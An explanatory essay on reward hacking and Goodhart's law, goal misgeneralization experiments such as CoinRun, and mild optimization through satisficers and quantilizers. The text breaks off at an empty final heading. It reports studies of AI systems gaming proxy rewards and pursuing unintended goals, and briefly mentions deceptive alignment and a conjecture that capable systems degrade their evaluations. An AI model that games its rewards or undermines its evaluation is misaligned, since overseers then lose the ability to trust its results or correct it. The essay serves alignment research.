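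Suppose two options have true values drawn from a standard normal distribution. The first scores 3 on a test whose noise has variance 1, so its expected value is 3 / 2 = 1.5. The second scores 2 on a test whose noise has variance 0.25, so its expected value is 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. The corrected estimates favour the second option, and whoever picks it has no reason to expect its true value to fall short of the estimate. As Manheim and Garrabrant say, the information lost to noise is still gone. If every test is equally noisy, the correction lowers expectations without changing the choice.

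### Rewarding one task out of two

Noise explains why a proxy disappoints, but not why rewarding it changes what people do. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of this effect, a multitask version of the principal-agent problem. The agent divides effort among several tasks, some of which the principal can measure much better than others. A bonus for a measured task draws more effort to it, partly by taking effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less of everything else. When the unmeasured work matters enough, the principal may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even for a task it can measure well.

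Wang and Huang (2026) apply this model to AI in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, and call their central result a specific instance of Holmström and Milgrom's. In their version, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among tasks, or aspects of quality, and its evaluators measure only some of them. Each task has a true value w, and each measured task also has a reward weight r. The *alignment gap* λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than what the principal wants, drives the system's behaviour. The system acts as if a measured task were worth λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one (1 − λ)w.

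Suppose there are two tasks, each with a true value of 1, and effort e on a task produces quality √e. The budget is 1, the alignment gap is 0.5, and the evaluators measure only the first task, with a reward weight of 2. The first task then counts for 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and the second for 0.5, so the system maximises

1.5√e₁ + 0.5√e₂, with e₁ + e₂ = 1

With square-root returns, the agent's best split of effort is in proportion to the squares of the weights, 2.25 to 0.25, so the measured task gets 0.9 of the effort and the unmeasured one gets 0.1. The total value to the principal is √0.9 + √0.1, or about 1.26, compared with 2√0.5, or about 1.41, for an even split.

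Wang and Huang say that their conclusion follows from axioms no alignment researcher should deny, and that reward hacking is therefore a structural equilibrium and not a correctable bug. But the conclusion depends almost entirely on a separate assumption, the formula for the weights. The formula adds a positive amount to the weight of every measured task and nothing to that of any unmeasured one, so the weights favour measured tasks before the proof begins. The proof then only has to show that a system which maximises these weights will shift its effort towards measured tasks.

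The example also leaves out a benefit of rewards that the older model includes. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a bonus can make the agent work harder overall, so they reach a fixed wage only under some conditions. In the example, the effort budget is fixed and the system already weights the tasks correctly, so rewarding one task can only do harm, and the best reward weight is 0. Wang and Huang rule out that weight, but with it both tasks would count for 0.5, the effort would split evenly and the value would return to 1.41.

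Two further results were meant to go beyond the economics. The first is an index, the weight a task has for the system divided by its true value, which developers could compute before releasing a model. An index above 1 on a measured task supposedly means that the system will put too much effort into it. This fails with three equally valued tasks if two of them have reward weights of 5 and 1.2. The second task has an index of 1.1 but receives about 12% of the effort, well below the third it should get, because the first task crowds it out. The underlying idea, that developers can often inspect a reward model and work out what it overvalues, still holds. An employer can rarely do the same with a bonus scheme.

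The second result, that reward hacking gets worse as AI systems acquire more tools, doesn't follow from the model. Coverage plausibly shrinks, since every pair of tools can interact. Ten tools may create 55 things to check and a hundred tools 5,050, while evaluation budgets grow more slowly. But in this model, smaller coverage doesn't imply more harm. If the earlier example had a thousand equally valued tasks and only one were measured, the ideal value would be 31.62 and the system would achieve 31.56. Coverage would fall from a half to a thousandth, and the loss would fall from 0.15 to 0.06, because the unmeasured tasks keep their correct weights relative to one another and now make up almost all of the work. For the claim to hold, the reward on measured tasks would have to grow as coverage shrinks.

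Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system will move from gaming a fixed evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself. They name the two stages after Goodhart and Campbell, and say they have not proved the conjecture.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise, improving the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

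Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. Suppose the proxy assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because raising the proxy score means cleaning at least one more of the first two rooms, which makes up for any loss from neglecting the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which have a higher total true value.

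The first proxy, which looked safe, is also hackable if the robot can act at random. One policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, so it scores 0.5 on both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time, so it scores 0.4 on the proxy and 1.4 on the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

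Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same score or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. (Their abstract mentions only the first case.) This remains true if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy. But for a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither scores them all equally nor ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

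This goes further than the older laws, under which proxies tend to fail but the ones that can't are not identified. The definition is also very strict, because a proxy counts as hackable if it undervalues some excellent policy, even one that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call the definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable reward need not lead to any hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a less strict definition, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulator. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition for its own guarantee.

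If almost no proxy is safe under unlimited optimisation, designers have to limit either the policies or the optimisation. One proposal for limiting optimisation is the quantilizer, which chooses at random among the better options instead of taking the best.

### Measuring the damage

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how much optimisation is too much, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Developers commonly train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its outputs, and then optimised a language model's answers to score well on the proxies.

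They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the trained system's outputs have moved from those of the original. One method of optimisation was *best-of-n*: generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method the true score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The score rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, numbers chosen only for illustration, the peak comes at d = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues settled on the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than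 a smaller one.

The old theory of noise accounts for part of this. If the proxy were the true score plus independent normal noise, the expected true score would be a fixed fraction of the proxy score and would never fall as the proxy score rose. It did fall, so noise can't be the whole explanation, and Gao and colleagues attributed most of the rest to the extremal type. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and go on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues saw no adversarial effects and expected none from models that weak, but they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. Their setup also left out any gap between what human judges choose and what people really want.

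Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall outside language models. They ran reinforcement learning in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with pairs of true and proxy rewards that differed by varying amounts. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. They also derived a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall, though it gives up some reward.

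### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers often penalize KL divergence to keep a language model close to its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty did no more than stopping training early would have. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail completely when the proxy's errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function.

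Suppose the original model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t³, purely through error. A new policy raises that probability to 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The KL divergence is about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. The average reward can therefore rise by any amount with almost no penalty, while nearly all of the policy's answers stay the same and are no more useful. With a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−t), the same gain would have required a KL divergence close to 10, however large t was. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty makes true quality grow without limit, provided that quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper bound.

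They then examined two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed. The best answer an automated search found for one of them was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have raised KL divergence by about 13 and reward by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but it also means heavy tails probably don't explain the curves Gao and colleagues measured.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reaches similar conclusions without assuming any particular training method. It examines whether the proxy and the goal still correlate among the top-scoring candidates. With normally distributed errors, the correlation fades very slowly. With a bounded goal and errors that follow a power law, a kind of heavy-tailed distribution, the correlation turns negative, and selecting harder makes the outcome worse. The paper estimates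 that even a correlation of 0.99 across all candidates doesn't justify keeping fewer than about the top 14%, and that keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal has a heavier tail than the errors, the proxy remains excellent.

Most of these results assume that the errors are independent of the goal, which Kwa and colleagues concede is probably false in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption. When goal and error are both normal and the goal varies more than the error, a higher proxy score still means a higher expected goal, whatever the correlation between them. This can fail when the error varies more. If the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point on the proxy lowers the expected goal by a quarter of a point, even though neither distribution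 has a heavy tail.

In their second example, large errors are heavy-tailed and tend to occur where the goal is low, so selecting for the proxy drives the expected goal towards zero, its minimum. Contrary to the usual lesson about tails, the expected goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Doubling the proxy threshold cuts it to a quarter when the tail's exponent is 3, and to a sixteenth when the exponent is 5. To tell whether a proxy is safe to optimize, a developer therefore needs to know whether the largest errors fall on good or bad outcomes, as well as how heavy the tails are.

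## Shortcut learning and goal misgeneralization

In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic. When his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked a question, Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof and earned a treat. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Questioners moved very slightly when the count reached the right number, and Hans had learned to stop tapping when he saw it.

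Von Osten rewarded correct answers, which were what he wanted, but his horse learned something else that earned the same treats. A flawed proxy therefore can't explain the failure. Neural networks can fail in the same way, and researchers have studied the problem as "shortcut learning" in machine learning and "goal misgeneralization" in alignment.

### The machine-learning terms

A *distribution shift* is a change between the conditions in which a system learns and those in which it is later used. Pfungst created one when he used questioners who didn't know the answer. A *spurious correlation* is a pattern in the training data that has no causal connection to the task, such as the link between a questioner's movements and the answer to a sum.

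*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a *shortcut* as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data of the same kind, but fails when conditions change. The paper presents the term as a common name for problems that others had called dataset bias, the Clever Hans effect or, in animal psychology, unintended cue learning. In one example, rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, despite their poor colour vision, were actually using the smell of the paint.

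*Underspecification* is a property of the training procedure. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues (2020) use the word when a procedure can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the training conditions but behave differently elsewhere. An example in Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, shows how little it takes. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. Her true score for a flight is

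−1 × cost − 5 × stops − 3 × (1 if at night)

In both choices the assistant saw, she took a non-stop night flight over flights with one stop. Weights of +1 on price, −5 on stops and +2 on night flights explain those choices as well as her own weights do. Now suppose she must choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight priced at 3 and a night flight priced at 9. She would score them −3 and −12 and prefer the day flight. The assistant scores them 3 and 11, so it books the more expensive night flight.

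*Causal confusion* occurs when a system that learns by imitating an expert mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for the cause of that action. In the standard example, from Pim de Haan and colleagues (2019), a system learns to drive from recordings that show the dashboard, where a light comes on when the driver brakes. The system learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives worse than a system that never saw the dashboard.

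### The alignment terms

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) considers what happens if training produces a *mesa-optimizer*, a system that itself searches among possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making that objective match the one used in training. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the training objective match what people want, and reward hacking is a failure of outer alignment.

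Researchers in *meta-learning*, the study of systems that learn how to learn, had already used training to produce a kind of optimizer. In 2016 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues trained one network to adjust the weights of another, instead of using an update rule written by an engineer. Around the same time, two other groups trained networks on many related tasks until the networks could learn a new task without further changes to their weights.

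These learned optimizers overlap with mesa-optimizers, but the terms don't mean the same thing. Andrychowicz's network applies an update rule, which needn't involve searching or representing an objective. Its designers also set out to make an optimizer, whereas a mesa-optimizer may appear without anyone intending it. The older work does show that training can put a learning algorithm inside a network. It is much weaker evidence that the algorithm will pursue an objective of its own, which is the part that worried Hubinger and colleagues. (Their worst case, deceptive alignment, is closer to the trojans of computer security.)

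*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the one intended in training. It can happen without any inner search. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, initially called it "objective robustness failure". They later adopted the current name from Shah and colleagues, partly to avoid having two terms for one phenomenon. Forum writers had discussed related worries since at least 2016, under names such as "optimization daemons". They often compared training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them wanting food and love. Langosco and colleagues credit the same observation and analogy to a 2010 paper on reinforcement learning by Satinder Singh and colleagues.

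Researchers don't use the newer terms consistently either. Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization, and use "inner misalignment" for any gap between the training objective and the resulting behaviour. Langosco and colleagues treat mesa-optimization as separate from goal misgeneralization because a mesa-optimizer might pursue the right objective, and they are correct under Hubinger's definition.

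### Stars, moons and a coin

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged the same way. When the stars and moons could appear anywhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape.

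The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization has a similar design. CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must avoid monsters and pits to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

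Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them and missed it in about 41%, a figure that includes levels where it ran past the coin, died or got stuck. This was only slightly better than a scripted player that just moved and jumped to the right, which got the coin 55.50% of the time because many coins lie in the way. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward as before. The coin may still have influenced behavior slightly, because Langosco's agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent blind to coins would have.

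### Are they the same failure?

In both experiments the training data were ambiguous. Shape and location always agreed in the pictures, and the coin was always at the right-hand end in the game. Each network learned the feature that its designers didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues cite the earlier work on shortcuts and underspecification, and Shah and colleagues say that spurious correlations in image classification can be viewed as goal misgeneralization. One of their examples is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow, and they give its misgeneralized goal as "detect snow". Both groups used a new term for part of a known problem and credited the earlier work, so this isn't an independent rediscovery.

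In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, often with one target followed by another. If the second target shared a feature with the first, the agents learned to value its new feature much less than they otherwise would. Machine-learning researchers call a similar effect gradient starvation, and animal psychologists call one blocking. In blocking, an animal that has learned that a light predicts food may fail to learn that a sound presented with the light also predicts it.

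Other results from image recognition are less reliable guides to how agents generalize. Earlier studies had found that convolutional networks rely more on shape than on colour, and Brown and Young's agents mostly did too. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

The two terms come apart in other cases. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" so broadly that it includes reward hacking, such as a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. That is a fault in the reward, which goal misgeneralization excludes. Even narrower definitions don't line up exactly. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) divides what a robot sees into a causal feature u, such as the shape of the object it should pick up, and a shortcut feature v, such as the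 background. A policy is free of the shortcut if

P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

which means that once u is known, v makes no difference to the probability of any action a. By this definition, the CoinRun agent follows a shortcut if u is the coin's position and v is the end of the level.

Another of Langosco's experiments fits the idea of shortcut learning less well. An agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so gathering every key was sensible. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Its goal had misgeneralized, but the link between keys and reward was not spurious, because opening a chest always required a key.

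*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse case. Yang and colleagues trained a language model to use web search for factual questions and to run code for mathematical ones. During training, they attached an irrelevant tag, resembling a web-index label, to every factual question. When they later put the tag on school mathematics problems, the model searched the web in 40.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy hardly changed, at 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without. This is a shortcut, but it does not meet Langosco's definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires low reward in the new conditions, because the model still received nearly all of the reward. Yang and colleagues cite neither Langosco nor Shah, although they too study agents trained by reinforcement learning that use a skill in the wrong situation.

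The main argument for a separate term is that a competent agent with the wrong goal can do more harm than one that breaks down. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot skilfully and kept losing points, even though it could observe its own score. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the experimenters instead turned the agent's view upside down, it only got stuck.

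However, competence doesn't always make a wrong goal more harmful. The CoinRun agent collected more than half the coins by accident, while an agent that fell into the first pit would have collected hardly any. The harm depends on how much the wrong goal conflicts with the right one. Classifiers can also do harm, since a misread X-ray can kill a patient. But as systems improve, an agent can pursue a wrong goal further, through a long series of actions, whereas a classifier that relies on snow still produces one wrong label at a time.

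### Can the difference be defined without goals?

Geirhos and colleagues recommend a version of Morgan's Canon, the rule that psychologists should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one explains its behaviour. By that rule, saying that a network "wants to reach the end of the level" seems to claim too much when the network moves right. A useful definition of goal misgeneralization should therefore distinguish it from other failures by behaviour alone.

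Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's path: that the system is an *agent* trying to reach some goal, or that it is a *device* following a fixed rule from observations to actions. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward is low and the agent explanation makes the path more probable. They tried this on a grid where the goal had moved. Paths that headed efficiently for the goal's old square were about eight million times more probable under the agent explanation, while random paths were about 14 times more probable under the device explanation. But they had scripted all of these paths, and they concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. It also requires a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each.

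Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without requiring reinforcement learning or a list of probabilities. They call behaviour *consistent* with a goal if it can be seen as performing some task well, and they call a model *capable* of a task if a little tuning would make it perform that task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal instead. In one of their examples, a language model saw ten worked problems, each with two unknown quantities to ask about. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked, "What's 6?" This behaviour is consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

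This definition doesn't depend on what is inside the network, but it risks being too broad, because almost any behaviour performs some task well if one can choose the task afterwards. Shah and colleagues require a "non-trivial" task, which leaves room for judgement, and they admit that their definition of capability is provisional. Under their definition, the stars-and-moons network could also count as misgeneralizing, with reporting location as its goal, if a little retraining would teach it to use shape. Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, think that goals and capabilities are difficult to separate in a classifier.

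Brown and Young used a more demanding behavioural test. They had 108 agents choose between pairs of objects, most of which had never been paired as a choice in training. They assigned each object a score so that the difference between two scores predicted how often an agent would choose one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. An agent that had broken down would be unlikely to choose so consistently.

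But the test doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from responding to features. Brown and Young also predicted the agents' choices quite well by adding up a weight for each colour and shape, so an agent's "goal" in these mazes may be little more than a set of learned feature weights. CoinRun gives another reason not to look for a single goal inside a network. Langosco's agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimates were highest beside the end wall, with or without a coin there. But when the experimenters made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes where it got that far.

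Goal misgeneralization can therefore be distinguished as skilled performance of a task that nobody intended, without assuming that the network has a goal. An observer still has to name the task, so whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization will sometimes depend on who describes it.

### Do remedies for shortcuts work on goals?

The usual remedy for a shortcut is to add training examples in which the shortcut fails, and this works on CoinRun. Langosco's agent improved greatly when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In Shah and colleagues' version, scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The share of such examples needed varies widely. Yang and colleagues' model stopped misusing web search when 30% of the examples with a particular cue broke the pattern, but not when 20% did.

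Designers who don't know which pattern to break can train a system to form several hypotheses that all fit the data, and then choose between them. Others had developed this idea for image classifiers, and Armstrong and colleagues applied it to CoinRun. Their agent was shown levels where the coin had been moved, but received no reward there, and formed two hypotheses about what earned reward. After a person picked the right one, further training raised the agent's success rate from 59.13% to 71.70%. Without that help, an agent that pursued both hypotheses reached 65.42%. The improvement falls short of the paper's claim to have solved the problem, and the company that tested the method also owns it.

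*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why rare counterexamples may not be enough. Suppose a mouse earns up to 1 point per maze for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. If training can stop anywhere within 0.02 points of the best possible average, it may produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after training, and the mouse loses at least 0.5 points in each of those, its average loss is at least 0.45 points.

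Their remedy is to train the agent on the mazes where it has the most *regret*, the gap between the reward it gets and the most it could have gotten. Choosing the mazes with the lowest reward would fail, since those might be unsolvable. In this setting some policy has zero regret in every maze, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the lowest possible has an average regret of at most 0.02, however the mazes change. The method resembles an established remedy for spurious correlations, which trains a classifier to do well on the group of examples where it does worst, but the regret objective comes from decision theory.

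Regret-based training helped in practice, but it didn't always work. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training needed about 10% of mazes to have it elsewhere, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. In a version of the keys-and-chests game, one of these methods did worse than ordinary training because it estimated regret badly. When every maze supplied for training had the cheese in the corner, regret-based methods worked only if they could create mazes with it elsewhere.

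As a different remedy, Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each tool use was necessary, and subtracted half a point for each unnecessary one. The effect of the misleading cues fell almost to zero and accuracy on the mathematics problems held up, though they trained only one model for each condition. This remedy would not have helped in CoinRun, because as long as the coin is always at the far right, an agent heading for the wall makes no unnecessary moves.

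## Bounded rationality and limited optimization

If most proxies can be hacked and training can produce the wrong goal, a designer may want an AI system that doesn't pursue its goal as hard as it can. Alignment researchers were discussing such designs by the mid-2010s. By then, economists and psychologists had spent sixty years studying agents that settle for less than the best, though for a different reason.

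### Simon's house seller

Economic theory in the 1950s assumed a decision-maker who knew the available options, could put a value on every outcome and calculate which option was best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people facing complex choices do this. He wanted a theory of rational choice for agents with limited information and limited ability to compute. This approach became known as *bounded rationality*.

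Simon's main simplification was to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, with the boundary at an *aspiration level*. Someone selling a house might set that level at $15,000 and take the first offer that reaches it. The level rises if good offers come easily and falls if they don't. In 1956 he called this *satisficing*. He thought chess players do much the same when they look for a good move instead of the best one. He tried such a search on two middle-game positions, and it cut roughly 10²⁴ possible continuations to fewer than 100.

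When an agent cares about several things, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job, Simon gave each its own threshold. An outcome s is satisfactory if

Vᵢ(s) ≥ kᵢ for every i

where Vᵢ is its value on the i-th scale and kᵢ the threshold there. The agent never has to decide how much prestige a warm climate is worth.

It is tempting to summarise all this by saying that the agent stops when further search would cost more than it gains. But an agent that could work that out would still be optimizing. Simon's appendix shows how a fully informed seller would set the price: refuse any offer below what waiting is worth. Suppose each day brings one offer of $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, all equally likely, and the seller must sell by the third day. The third day's offer is worth $15,000 on average, so that is the lowest price to accept on the second day. On the first day, waiting is worth

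1/3 × 18,000 + 2/3 × 15,000 = 16,000

so the seller should hold out for $16,000. Real sellers don't know these probabilities. Simon's central argument was that agents generally don't know the costs of search either, so they start high and adjust as offers come in.

Later research divided along this line, according to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022). When the options, outcomes and probabilities are all known, satisficing usually does worse than optimizing. When nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the calculation is too long for any computer, a simple threshold can beat an elaborate model. *Satisficing* also points out the risk of a jingle fallacy, which is assuming that two ideas are the same because they share a name. Many behavioural economists associate "bounded rationality" with people's errors, whereas Simon insisted that it is not irrationality.

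### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian complained that Simon's work described real decision-makers but gave no general method for designing one. They wanted a standard that a machine could meet. A chess program that is certain to find the best move eventually is useless if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program that first works out how best to use its thinking time has the same problem, because working that out also takes time.

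Their solution was to optimize over programs instead of moves. For a machine M and a set of environments E, a *bounded-optimal* agent runs

the program l, among all programs M can run, that maximises V(l, M, E)

where V is the expected score. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results in tournament chess, although nobody knows which.

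A smaller example can be solved completely. A machine has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a known deadline of 8 seconds, it should run the slowest rule. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, the slowest rule finishes in time with probability 0.3, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The middle rule's expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the rules does better. An optimal program for this machine can therefore leave out the rule that gives the most valuable answer.

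Russell and Subramanian credit Simon and attribute the term "bounded optimality" to Eric Horvitz, who used it in 1987. They assume that the designer has scored outcomes correctly. If the score is a faulty proxy, a bounded-optimal program will hack the reward as effectively as any program the machine can run.

### Trying less hard on purpose

*Mild optimization* is nearly the opposite aim. Taylor et al. (2016) define it as the problem of designing AI systems that don't optimize more than they have to. They imagine a system that is told to make just 1,000 paperclips and uses every resource it can get to make sure it has made 1,000. Many systems at the time were mild optimizers only because they were weak. Taylor et al. list some older, related techniques, including early stopping in machine learning and limiting how deeply chess programs search so that people can enjoy playing against them.

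They also discuss satisficing, which Nick Bostrom had suggested for AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and trace the idea to Simon's 1956 paper. They object that a satisficer may still do something extreme, a problem Bostrom had acknowledged. A satisficer told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability might first consider making as many as physically possible, find that this plan meets the requirement, and carry it out.

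In Simon's theory, an aspiration level excludes plans that are too poor but doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent finds first. Simon noticed this gap, and wrote that no theory predicts the order in which a chess player examines moves. The order hardly matters in chess, since one forced mate is as good as another, but it matters a great deal if some of the acceptable plans are catastrophic.

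Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* to deal with this. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it chooses at random from the top fraction q of a distribution of actions:

1. Start with a *base distribution* γ, which gives every action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility, best first.
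3. Go down the ranking until the base probabilities add up to q.
4. Pick one of these actions at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With q = 1 the system just imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

Suppose a trading system can buy an index fund for a profit of 5, pick stocks for a profit of 8, or make 100 through a manipulation that crashes the market. Human traders choose these options with probabilities 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. A maximizer always crashes the market. A satisficer that accepts any profit of at least 7 crashes it if it considers the manipulation first. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses only between the last two options, picking stocks 99.9% of the time and crashing the market 0.1% of the time. Its expected profit is about 8.1, compared with 5.3 for the human traders.

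The guarantee follows from the last step. Write Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. An action it keeps has Q(a) = γ(a)/q, and an action it drops has Q(a) = 0. (If the cut-off falls partway through an action, that action gets only the remainder.) So for every action

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the cost of an action, which can be anything that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

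Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of an action drawn from the base distribution. If a random action from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are dangerous.

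No other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. A rule that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution would break the guarantee if all the cost lay in that action. Within that limit, a quantilizer maximizes expected utility by putting as much probability as possible on the highest-ranked actions.

Quantilizing also differs from the KL penalty that developers use on language models, because it limits every single action, while the penalty limits only an average. In the heavy-tailed example given earlier, a policy could make a rare high score ten million times as likely with almost no penalty. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make it at most a hundred times as likely. Best-of-n sampling has a similar cap. It can make an answer at most n times as likely, because the answer must be among the n that the system drew.

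### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound is useful only if actions drawn from the base distribution rarely lead to disaster. If one in fifty does, then q = 0.01 gives an upper bound of 2 on the probability of disaster, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Taylor et al. think the main difficulty is finding a distribution from which a random action is safe but an action in the top 1% will probably solve the task. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) have the same reservation in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, and add that quantilizing gives up some utility.

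These two demands conflict for hard tasks, because the cap applies to good actions as much as to bad ones. If only one in a million human plans would cure a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will pick such a plan with a probability of at most one in ten thousand. Setting q to one in a million could make the cure certain, but the bound would then also allow a one-in-a-million disaster to become certain.

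MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. More generally, risk can compound when a system quantilizes each choice separately. Suppose a disaster takes three steps and people take each with probability 0.01, so the base risk is again one in a million. If the system quantilizes at 0.01 at every step, and each of these steps makes up the top 1%, it will take all three. Drawing a complete plan at once restores the bound but requires a base distribution over complete plans. A commenter on the newsletter of the research group Forethought called how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

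### Is a quantilizer a satisficer?

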